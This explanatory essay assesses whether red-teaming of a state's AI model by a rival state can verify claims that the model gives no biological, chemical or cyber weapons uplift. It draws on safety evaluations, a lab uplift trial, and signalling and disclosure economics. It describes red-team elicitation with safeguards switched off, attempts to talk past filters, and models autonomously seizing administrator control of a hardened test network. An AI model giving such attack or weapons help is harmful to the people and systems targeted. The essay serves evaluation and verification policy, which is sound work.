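# Testing by rival states as evidence that an AI model gives no help with weapons

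## What is a no-uplift claim, and why would a rival doubt it?

Rival testing is a proposed way of checking what a government says about a dangerous AI model. One state lets experts from an unfriendly state search the model for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks. In the simplest case, State A announces that a model built by a company on its territory gives no meaningful help of this kind, and State B doubts it. A then invites B's virologists, chemists and hackers to get whatever help they can from the model. A's statement was false if they get meaningful help. If they get none, A can point out that the testers had a strong motive to find it.

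A no-uplift claim is a statement by the host state, State A, that its AI model gives no uplift. Uplift is the added ability to carry out a weapons or cyberattack task that a person or group gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to anyone who can already get the textbook. The model that A names and submits is the declared model. The rival state, State B, tests it with a red team, which is a group of specialists who try to make a system do what it should not do. Most of their work is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, further training and effort. A model that looks harmless after an afternoon of typed questions can look alarming after a month of testing with good software around it.

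A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model. Safeguards stop a model from giving help it is able to give. They include refusal training, which changes the weights. They also include filters (developers usually say "classifiers") and monitoring, which are separate from the weights and which the operator can switch off.

### Three claims under one name

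A government that declares a model free of weapons uplift could mean any of three things:

1. An inability claim: the model cannot help, whatever anyone does to it.
2. A safeguards claim: the model could help, but its safeguards keep users from getting that help.
3. A threshold claim: the model helps somewhat, but less than an agreed amount.

People run these together constantly, and a test that bears on one of them may be worthless for the others.

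To check an inability claim, testers have to turn the safeguards off, because they can't tell from a refusal what the model could have answered. This is normal practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests cyber skills with the developers' filters off to see the most a model can do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had its weapons red team work mostly on a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards against harmful answers. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thinks the effect is too small to change its conclusions, but a rival would want to check that for itself.

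To test a safeguards claim, by contrast, testers leave every safeguard on, as it is for customers, and try to talk or trick their way past. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, reports that AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included safeguard assessments alongside the tests of cyber skill. But the results can become outdated when the developer changes the safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because too many harmless questions were setting them off, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company kept its block on riskier work such as virology. The change may well have been sensible, but anyone who had tested the filters in July would have had to start again.

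To make a threshold claim, a developer needs a defined threshold and a way to measure how much better people do with the model than without it. So far developers have set the thresholds themselves. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential, and to use it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

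Placing a model against such lines takes a lot of judgment. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift from 0 (no better than a textbook or a web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic had picked these experts, and they were rating the same model on the same scale. Chemists working for two hostile governments could easily disagree more.

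### Which claims are still open in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, says the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and applies expanded biological safeguards. This is a safeguards claim about known weapons and a threshold claim about new ones, but not an inability claim. The company is also uncertain about the lower threshold, CB-1. It wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed that threshold, and that it assumes so out of caution.

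This position goes back at least to 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it under stricter safeguards (*System card*, 2025). Anthropic still reaches milder conclusions about less capable models. In June 2026 it called Claude Sonnet 5's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "limited", and added that it was uncertain about part of the question. A diplomat would struggle to name an observation that could prove "limited" wrong.

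No one can any longer claim that the strongest models are simply unable to carry out cyberattacks. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks). Earlier ranges had a weak path built in for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and was told only to gain administrator control of the research part of the network.

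Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In the spring, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model available, completed a much easier cyber range in only 3 of 10 attempts.

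*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test's limits. The safeguards were off. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so strictly speaking it tested the models' skill, not uplift. But if a person need only name a goal, pay $168 and wait a day, the model supplies nearly all of the ability needed to attack a network like this one.

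OpenAI does not claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to help with cyberattacks. At launch, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support the rating. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A government hosting such a model could still say that the filters block such help, but it could not honestly say that the model would be unable to give it without them.

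### A negative finding in biology

Biology is less settled, and it has produced the best public example of a study that looked for uplift and found little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught them how to do the work. They faced five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

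Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

That is decent evidence for a no-uplift claim about mid-2025 models used by beginners, but the details are less reassuring than the headline. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

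The main problem is the size of the trial. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues say their result does not estimate the worst case. Many participants were poor at getting help from the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models are also now well over a year old. State B would also object that beginners are the wrong people to study. If B fears a weapons programme run by A, the users will be trained scientists, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make better use of a model because they know what to ask and can spot its mistakes.

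### Why state B would not take A's word

The published no-uplift claims come mostly from developers, who choose the tasks and the experts, set the threshold, and can later change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, says the earlier threshold was help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer threshold is whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but to an outsider such as a rival government it looks like a higher bar.

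The developer also gains when the search finds nothing. A finding of serious uplift means tighter filters, annoyed customers and perhaps a delayed release for the developer, and an awkward admission for the host government. Companies do publish results that hurt them, however. OpenAI gave its own model its most severe cyber rating, and Anthropic assumes CB-1 when it could have argued against it. Still, B cannot tell whether a company looked hard or was relieved to find nothing.

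A search for uplift has no natural end, and whoever pays for it decides when to stop. Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable for a company, but a tester who stops early can miss what a model can do. In the AISI test, GPT-6 Astra's median time to break into Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so cutting off every run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes.

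Safeguards claims have a further weakness between states, because filters restrain customers but not the company that runs them or a government with power over that company. Anthropic had its biological weapons filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, a gap the company itself disclosed, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If B worries about terrorists using A's model, good filters are still worth testing, and they have some record of use. Anthropic has blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. But only an inability claim or a threshold claim would help if B is worried about A's own army.

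Outside testers answer some of this doubt. AISI, founded in 2023, says it has studied more than 30 advanced systems, in chemistry and biology as well as cyber. Developers also bring in private groups. OpenAI uses the security company Irregular, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR. METR, an American research organisation, studied whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, not whether it would help with weapons. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

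These testers are more independent than a developer's own staff, but most come from the developer's country or a friendly one. When AISI examines an OpenAI model, a British government body is checking a company from a close ally, the United States. To officials in Beijing or Moscow, that looks like one side checking itself. An American official would have the same doubt about a Chinese state laboratory's clean report on a Chinese model.

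## What does it prove when a hostile tester reports nothing?

Suppose State A stops relying on friendly testers and lets State B's experts search the declared model for uplift. After a few months, they issue a null report, a statement that they looked for uplift and found none. No failed search can prove that a model is harmless. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely B's experts were to find uplift if it was there, and on whether they would have told anyone.

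### The arithmetic of a failed search

Finding nothing is strong evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the thing. A glance round a kitchen can rule out an elephant but not ants. For an AI model, the detection probability, d, is the chance that a test finds uplift if the model can provide it.

Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model gives uplift. Assume for now that the tester reports everything it finds and never accuses a clean model, meaning one that gives no uplift. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of uplift after a null report:

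p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

The numerator is the probability that the model gives uplift and the tester misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the model gives no uplift, in which case the tester is certain to report nothing.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models give uplift, so p is 0.3. A friendly tester with a d of 0.5 finds uplift in 150 of the 300 and misses it in the other 150. It also files null reports on the 700 models that give no uplift, so 150 of its 850 null reports are wrong, and the chance of uplift after a null report is 17.6%. A hostile tester with a d of 0.9 misses only 30, so 30 of its 730 null reports are wrong, and the chance is 4.1%.

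A negative result from a weak test lowers suspicion only a little. If d were 0.36, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a 30% suspicion would fall only to 21.5%.

Nuclear inspectors also plan their work around the chance of detecting a problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary of inspection terms gives the example of checking fresh reactor fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. The agency also draws formal conclusions from searches that find nothing. If a country has accepted its fullest inspections and the agency finds "no indications" of diverted or undeclared material, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use.

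But the agency knows what it is looking for. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and it maps the ways a state could get that much. A red team can't do the same, because nobody can list every way a model might help with a weapon. The d of an AI test is therefore a matter of judgement, and A will estimate it to be higher than B does.

The formula also doesn't settle whether 4.1% is low enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were governments' judgements about how much doubt they could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. He writes of agreements on AI that "we will not prove the negative", and he would rather have governments say openly how much uncertainty remains. A 4%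 chance that a model helps petty hackers is probably tolerable, but the same chance that it helps someone start a pandemic may not be.

### Why would a rival search harder?

The case for a hostile tester depends on it having a higher d than a friendly one. B's experts can achieve this just by having more reason to keep testing, even if they are no cleverer than the friendly experts.

Each month in which the tester finds nothing lowers the chance of finding something the next month. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) uses the formula above to calculate how a hired investigator's chance of success falls over time. Suppose that a month's work has a 50% chance of finding uplift if it is there. At the start, the chance of finding it in the first month is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If the tester finds nothing that month, the probability that the model gives uplift falls to 17.6%, so the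 chance of finding it in the second month is only 8.8%. After further months without a finding, the chance is 4.8% in the third month, 2.5% in the fourth and 1.3% in the fifth.

A sensible tester stops when the chance of a find in the next month, multiplied by the value of a find, drops below the cost of another month's testing. A friendly laboratory that values a find at ten times the monthly cost stops after one month, with a d of 0.5. A rival with the same skills and tools, but that values a find at fifty times the monthly cost, tests for four months and reaches a d of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94.

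This effect depends on the kind of hostility. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models a decision-maker who consults an adviser. The adviser chooses how hard to investigate and can hide evidence but can't fake it. An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker about the facts works harder, because he expects the evidence to change her mind. He doesn't expect this if he shares her view of the facts and merely wants a different outcome. So the effect requires B to suspect the model. If B privately believes A's claim and just wants to embarrass A, it has much less reason to pay for a fourth month.

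An adviser who disagrees with the person he advises also hides evidence against his own view. B's experts might leave out of their report that the model's answers were useless, or call a thorough but failed attempt to get help "inconclusive". Che and Kartik find that some disagreement is still better than none, because a slight difference of opinion motivates the adviser and leads him to hide very little. That is a reason to choose a wary state as the tester rather than A's worst enemy.

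A simpler reason to take a hostile tester's report of nothing seriously is that it is unexpected. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a political leader information that a neutral adviser can't. It would be very unexpected for B to clear its rival's model. But the argument requires B's bias to run in one direction, and B may also have reasons not to report what it finds.

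### What if the rival hides its finds, or invents them?

If B's testers find a way to make A's model plan a serious attack, B may keep the method for its own use and report nothing. Or it may stay silent because explaining the method would show A how B's testers work. B could also gain from a false alarm, which might delay a product launch, frighten off A's customers or justify B's own weapons programme.

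Here are the same 1,000 imaginary models again, with two dishonest testers added.

| Tester | Null reports on models with uplift | Null reports on clean models | Chance of uplift after a null report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and honest, d = 0.5 | 150 | 700 | 17.6% |
| Hostile and honest, d = 0.9 | 30 | 700 | 4.1% |
| Hostile, d = 0.9, hides half its finds | 165 | 700 | 19.1% |
| Hostile, d = 0.9, accuses anyway in 40% of the cases where it finds nothing | 18 | 420 | 4.1% |

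The tester that hides half its finds discovers uplift in 270 models, reports 135 of them and files null reports on the other 135. It also files null reports on 30 models whose uplift it missed, so 165 of its 865 null reports (19.1%) are wrong. Its null reports are slightly less reliable than the friendly tester's, although it searched far better.

More searching can't make up for the finds that B hides. If B found uplift in all 300 models and hid half of those finds, 150 of its 850 null reports would be wrong, the same number as for a friendly tester who finds half and reports everything. An outsider should therefore use d multiplied by the share of finds that B reports in the formula. With a d of 0.9, B has to report at least 56% of what it finds to match the friendly tester.

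False accusations do a different kind of damage, because they make an accusation weaker evidence that a model gives uplift. Suppose B reports every real find, but also makes an accusation 40% of the time when it finds nothing. It finds nothing in 730 models and makes accusations against 292 of them, of which 280 are clean and 12 give uplift that B missed. Adding the 270 real finds makes 562 accusations, of which 282, or 50.2%, are right. If B were honest, all its accusations would be right.

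Inventing findings doesn't make B's null reports any less reliable. B doesn't know which of the 730 models are clean, so its false accusations fall on clean and unclean models in proportion to their numbers. It files fewer null reports, but 4.1% of them are still wrong. Invention makes B's accusations less reliable, whereas concealment does this to its null reports, so the two problems need different remedies.

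### Who has to believe the report?

B doesn't need a report, because it knows what its own experts found. If they searched hard and found nothing, B's doubts should shrink, whatever it tells the world. B presumably starts out more suspicious than a neutral state would. If its p is 0.6, a search of its own that has a d of 0.9 and finds nothing lowers p to 0.13. A null report from one of A's friends, with a d of 0.5, would lower it only to 0.43, even if B fully believed the report.

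B's leaders face a smaller version of the problem, because they depend on their testers, who may exaggerate to protect a budget or skip the dull parts of the work. But a government can check on its own staff and replace them.

A third country, State C, is in a much worse position to judge the result. C may be deciding whether to buy A's model or sign a treaty that relies on A's claim, but it has only B's public statement and must guess how often B hides findings and how often it invents them. A test could therefore settle the dispute between A and B but be nearly worthless to everyone else. B might even keep accusing A in public after it had stopped worrying in private. C could still learn something from B's behavior. If B denounces the model as a weapon but lets its own universities use it, C can conclude that B doesn't believe its own accusation.

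### What economic theory says about interested parties

Economists have worked on C's problem for forty years, often with courtrooms in mind, and several of their results support relying on biased sources. Those results depend on assumptions that rival testing only partly meets.

The classic paper is Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). As Beniers and colleagues summarise it, the parties can conceal information but can't falsify it. A sophisticated decision-maker understands their motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. A naive one learns only what the parties tell her, but she does better when there are several with conflicting interests, because one will want to reveal what another would rather hide.

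Even if states A and B are bitter enemies, they can share an interest in hiding a dangerous test result from a third state, C. If B finds a way to get weapons help from A's model and wants to keep it, B has a reason not to report it. A may not know about the discovery, but it would also want it kept secret, because it has told the world that its model gives no such help.

C can't tell an honest null report from a dishonest one, because a tester that found nothing has no way to prove that it found nothing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) makes the same assumption about the informants in its model. B's silence would be revealing if everyone knew that B held evidence.

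#### Why two partisans can beat one neutral

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a more encouraging argument. A decision-maker wants to know the points for and against a policy, but she can't check how hard her investigators work and can only reward them according to the decision she makes. If a single investigator finds a strong point on each side, she makes the same decision as if he had found nothing, so he has little reason to search. If she assigns each side to a different investigator, both have something to gain from searching.

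The assumption that effort is hidden is realistic, since nobody outside a red team can tell how hard it tried. The assumption about rewards is less realistic, because C doesn't pay B and can't adjust what B stands to gain. B's motive comes from its rivalry with A, for better or worse. Beniers and colleagues also assume that investigators cannot forge or conceal evidence, and that a search never finds something that doesn't exist. B can violate each of these assumptions about evidence.

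Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates for himself with one who lets the two sides argue. Letting them argue gives better results, even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets him draw a conclusion even when neither side has produced anything decisive. An earlier version, Shin (1996), attributed the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's knowledge is worth more than the one before.

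In rival testing, the burden of proof naturally falls on B. It has had months with the model and badly wants to find something, so if it reports nothing, C should lean towards A. This is the central argument for hostile testers put in legal terms, and it has the same weakness. Shin's parties choose what to disclose in order to win the case, but B may care more about keeping a working method to itself than about winning.

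Even under assumptions friendlier to partisans, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither system always does better. Partisans bring the most favourable evidence they can find, while an ideal neutral investigator reports the average. C would want both kinds of evidence about an AI model, because the best answer in ten thousand tries shows roughly what a determined enemy could get, and the average answer is closer to what an ordinary criminal would get.

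#### When telling is expensive

Kartik and colleagues' model comes closest to B's position because in it disclosure can harm the informant. One of their examples is a drinks company that has to reveal a secret recipe to competitors when it lists its ingredients. B's equivalent secret is its method of elicitation. In the model, an informant reveals evidence only if it is favourable enough to outweigh the harm, so B would report its dramatic finds and keep the modest ones to itself. A null report would then be fairly good evidence against dramatic uplift. But Kartik and colleagues assume the harm is fixed, and B might lose more by revealing a more powerful find, so it could end up hiding its best ones.

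They also show that a second informant can make matters worse. Suppose an informant is undecided about revealing evidence when doing so would have a downside for him. He expects any other honest evidence to move the decision-maker towards what he, the informant, already knows to be true. He therefore gains less by revealing his own evidence, and withholds it. This holds even if the other informant is on the opposite side.

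Adding a second tester can backfire if it leads B to report less, but this is a danger mainly when the second tester is weak. Suppose B has a 90% chance of finding uplift that exists and reports half its finds, and C adds an independent tester with a 50% chance. If B still reports half its finds, null reports from both leave a 10.5% chance of uplift, much lower than a null report from either alone would. But if the second tester has only a 10% chance of finding uplift, and its presence leads B to report less than about 43% of its finds, C would have been better off without it.

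All this reverses if a tester loses more by hiding a find than by reporting it, for example because it faces a heavy penalty when a concealed find comes to light. Each additional tester then makes the others more willing to report what they find. So C should want several rivals to test the same model, and some punishment for a state that kept quiet about uplift which another tester later found. It would be hard to prove that the state had found the uplift and not just missed it.

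The punishment can also discourage investigation. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, show that a source who must reveal everything has no reason to investigate if he only wants to influence someone else, because he expects the evidence to leave her opinion unchanged on average. Some freedom to conceal can therefore increase how much information he reveals. This is a serious worry with a hired partisan, but less so with B, which wants to know for its own safety whether A's model can help to build weapons.

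### Replaying a find

The papers discussed so far assume that informants can't lie outright. Emons and Fluet (2009) drop this assumption in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*. In their model, the two parties to a lawsuit can exaggerate, but bigger lies cost them more in invented documents and expensive experts. An arbiter who knows these costs can work back from an exaggerated claim to the truth. But a state whose evidence is secret can spend almost nothing on a lie, so if B announces that its classified tests found something terrible, C can't use the same method to infer what they really found.

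The remedy is to require B to demonstrate its finding. B gives a panel the exact prompts, software and settings it used, and the panel runs them on the declared model to see whether the dangerous answer appears. If B trained the model further before testing it, the panel also needs that altered copy.

One attempt is not enough, because a model can respond differently each time. If B's method works one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten runs and a 96% chance in thirty. The two sides have to agree on the number of runs before testing starts, or they will argue about it later.

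In the earlier example, half of B's accusations were true. If a panel confirmed all the true ones and rejected 95% of the invented ones, about 95% of the accusations it confirmed would be true. B would probably also invent fewer, because the panel would be likely to reject them publicly.

A panel can't do the same for a null report. It can repeat every attempt in B's notes and confirm that each one fails, but it can't repeat any successful attempt that B left out. Another team could run a new search, but that search would have its own detection probability, and the team may share the first team's blind spots.

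Replay also gives B more reason to conceal a find, because B has to hand over its method to prove it, and A will want to see the method too, if only to defend itself. Who sits on the panel therefore matters. For disputes about how states might cheat on an AI agreement, Daley suggests a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts, who would protect the methods and publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. The same arrangement would suit a dangerous find, since nobody wants the prompts made public. But Daley also warns that if the parties don't trust the panel, there will be no shared assurance.

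### A capability is not yet uplift

Suppose B's method works when replayed, and the panel sees the model explain a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. This confirms a capability, but to establish uplift the panel still has to check whether the explanation is correct, whether a textbook already gives it, and whether the people B worries about could use it.

B's result is harder to judge because B tests with its own experts. Unlike beginners such as those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a virologist who already knows the answer can steer a model towards it with well-chosen questions. The gap between experts and beginners is smaller in cyberattacks, where a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can do nearly all the work itself.

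Even an honest tester with reproducible findings will sometimes accuse a clean model. Suppose B finds a real but unimportant capability in one clean model out of five. Out of the 1,000 models, it now makes 270 correct accusations and 140 mistaken ones, so only 66% of its accusations are right. Replaying the findings doesn't reveal which accusations are mistaken, because all 410 findings are real.

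Letting A answer does help. A can produce the textbook page or get the same explanation from an older model that anyone can download, and the panel can check either as easily as it checked B's find. At this stage rival testing looks much more like the contest Dewatripont and Tirole had in mind, in which each side can produce evidence for its own case. B naturally goes first, because A has nothing to look for until B has found something. Beniers and colleagues find that letting one side search first and the other respond can be cheaper, though it makes the decision slower or the search less complete.

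The panel will find it hardest to judge whether the help is correct and usable, because it can't ask anyone to build the weapon. It could ask experts, but the chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed widely. It could instead run a trial with harmless stand-in tasks, but the trial would have to be larger than the one by Hong and colleagues to settle the question.

A null report avoids most of this trouble, because if B's experts really could get no useful help from the model, they have nothing to compare with a textbook. The exception is help that nobody thinks to count. Hong and colleagues, for example, saw the group with AI lead at nearly every step. A red team looking for secrets could spend months testing a model that gives this kind of help and honestly report that it had found nothing.

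## Does agreeing to be tested by a rival show anything in itself?

When a host state agrees to let a rival's experts test its model, the agreement is some evidence, even before the test begins, that the model doesn't help with weapons, because a host that was lying about this might have refused. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the test is to catch a lie. A host that expects a weak test can agree whether or not its model helps with weapons, so its agreement shows very little.

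### What makes a signal believable

The theory of costly signals began with a model of job applicants in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education costs the weaker applicants twice as much, in effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain diploma and 1 to everyone else, and the diploma costs a weak applicant 1.5 and a strong one 0.75. A weak applicant would net 0.5 with the diploma and 1 without it, so he doesn't study for it. A strong applicant would net 1.25 with it and 1 without it, so she does. The diploma sorts them correctly even if the course taught nothing useful.

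This works only because the diploma is harder for one group to earn than for the other. Spence points out that if it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An act is therefore believable only if it is harder for those with something to hide than for others, no matter how hard it is overall.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send. They can sink costs by bearing them up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will bear only if they fail to follow through. The usual example is a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking.

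Inviting hostile testers combines two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. The secrets that leak during the test are a sunk cost, since the host loses them whether its claim is true or false. The penalty for a false claim works like tied hands, since an honest host doesn't expect to face it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that real cases of sinking costs usually involve other kinds of cost as well.

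The invitation is also an attempt at reassurance, which Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* is harder than making a threat. A state that is willing to fight can stake its reputation on a threat without expecting to lose it, because it never expects to back down. A peaceful state usually has to give something up to prove that it is peaceful, such as weapons it might need against a third country. Some peaceful states therefore make only modest gestures, which hostile states can copy more easily. Testing by a rival raises the same difficulty because it can leak secrets.

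Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can still reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Agreeing to be tested by a rival can therefore reassure only if an honest host is more willing than a dishonest one to risk a hostile search.

### When would a dishonest host refuse?

Let B be the host's gain if others believe its claim, L its loss from leaked secrets, d the probability that the testers catch a false claim, and K the host's penalty if they do. From here on, B refers only to this gain, and State B is called "the rival". A host that refuses the test gets zero. Assume for now that the host knows the truth about its model and that the testers never judge a true claim false.

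An honest host gains B and loses L, so it accepts if B > L. A dishonest host gains B only if the testers miss the uplift, pays K if they find it, and loses L either way. On average it gets:

(1 − d)B − dK − L

It refuses if this is less than zero, which is the case when:

d > (B − L) / (B + K)

With B = 10, L = 4 and K = 10, the cut-off is 6/20, or 0.3.

| Detection probability | Honest host's gain from accepting | Dishonest host's average gain from accepting | Who accepts |
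|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2 | Both |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 | The honest host; the dishonest one has nothing to gain or lose |
| 0.5 | 6 | −4 | Only the honest host |
| 0.9 | 6 | −12 | Only the honest host |

When d is 0.2, both the honest and the dishonest host agree to be tested, so the rival learns nothing from their agreement. It also learns little from a null result, because the test is so weak. When d is 0.5, the dishonest host refuses, so the rival could in principle trust any host that agrees.

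Leakage alone can't separate honest hosts from liars, because both lose the same 4. If the test had no chance of finding anything, both would accept when L was below 10 and refuse when it was higher. A government that points to the secrets it is risking therefore has a weaker argument than it may think. Higher leakage does lower the cut-off (to 0.1 if L is 8), because a liar then gains less by accepting, but the test must still have some chance of catching the liar. Leakage would separate the hosts by itself only if liars lost more from it. That is possible, since a host whose model helps with weapons may give that help to its rival.

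The penalty matters more. Without one, the cut-off would be 0.6, and with a penalty (K) of 50 it would be 0.1. But it isn't obvious who would impose it. Voters often dislike concessions to a rival, so they may not mind if their leader cheated that rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders for breaking assurances either not at all or less than for failing to carry out threats. Allies might punish a state that cheats, but only if they disapprove of the cheating, the state needs them, and they could realistically leave. K may therefore be small unless the two sides agree on a penalty in advance.

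The condition also depends on what the host believes about d, since it has to decide whether to agree before the test takes place. A dishonest host that underrates the testers will agree to a test that catches it, and one that overrates them will refuse a test it would have passed.

If only honest hosts agreed to be tested, the rival would expect to find nothing and would have little reason to pay for a long search. Then d would fall, and lying would become worthwhile again. The rival should therefore expect some liars among the hosts that agree. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff, but he treated each kind of cost separately and admitted that the logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) found that bluffing becomes possible when a single act, such as mobilising an army, both sinks costs and ties hands.

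Agreeing to be tested can be useful evidence even if some liars agree and some honest hosts refuse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 hosts have models that give uplift, and all 1,000 are offered a test that detects uplift 90% of the time (d = 0.9). If 630 of the 700 honest hosts accept, along with 60 reckless or overconfident liars, the chance that a host that accepts is lying is 60 in 690, or 8.7%, before the test starts. After a null report, it falls to 0.9%. If every host had to take the test, the chance after a null report would be 4.1%.

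### Is a refusal an admission?

In the same example, 240 liars and 70 honest hosts refuse, so 77% of those that refuse are lying. Refusing therefore doesn't prove that a host is lying, though two famous papers on what sellers tell buyers seem to suggest that it does.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Since buyers always assume the lowest number that fits his words, he does best by telling them the exact number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman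 who can withhold facts about his product, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

If this applied to AI models, hosts whose models give no help with weapons would be eager to have them tested, and only hosts whose models do give help would refuse. A host that let chemists test its model but not hackers would in effect be admitting that the model helps with cyberattacks.

But both results assume that disclosure has no cost. Grossman limits his to facts that cost almost nothing to state and check, like the number of apples in a box. Milgrom assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Letting a rival's experts work on a model for months is much more costly. If L is greater than B, even an honest host refuses, and the rival can't tell it from a dishonest one.

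In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on a well-known accounting model, Zhu likewise points out that when a company keeps quiet to protect its secrets, investors can't tell whether the news it is withholding is good or bad.

A refusal is weaker evidence of lying when more of the honest hosts also refuse. If 350 of the 700 honest hosts refused, along with the same 240 liars, the chance that a refusing host was lying would be 41%. If leaks were so damaging that all 1,000 hosts refused, the chance would be 30%, the same as before the test was offered.

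Even honest states will probably often refuse to be tested by a rival. Daley expects a state under inspection to judge the risk of giving access by the worst case, including what a rival could later learn from stored data with better tools. The rival can't see that estimate, so it can't check whether a state that objects because of spying is sincere.

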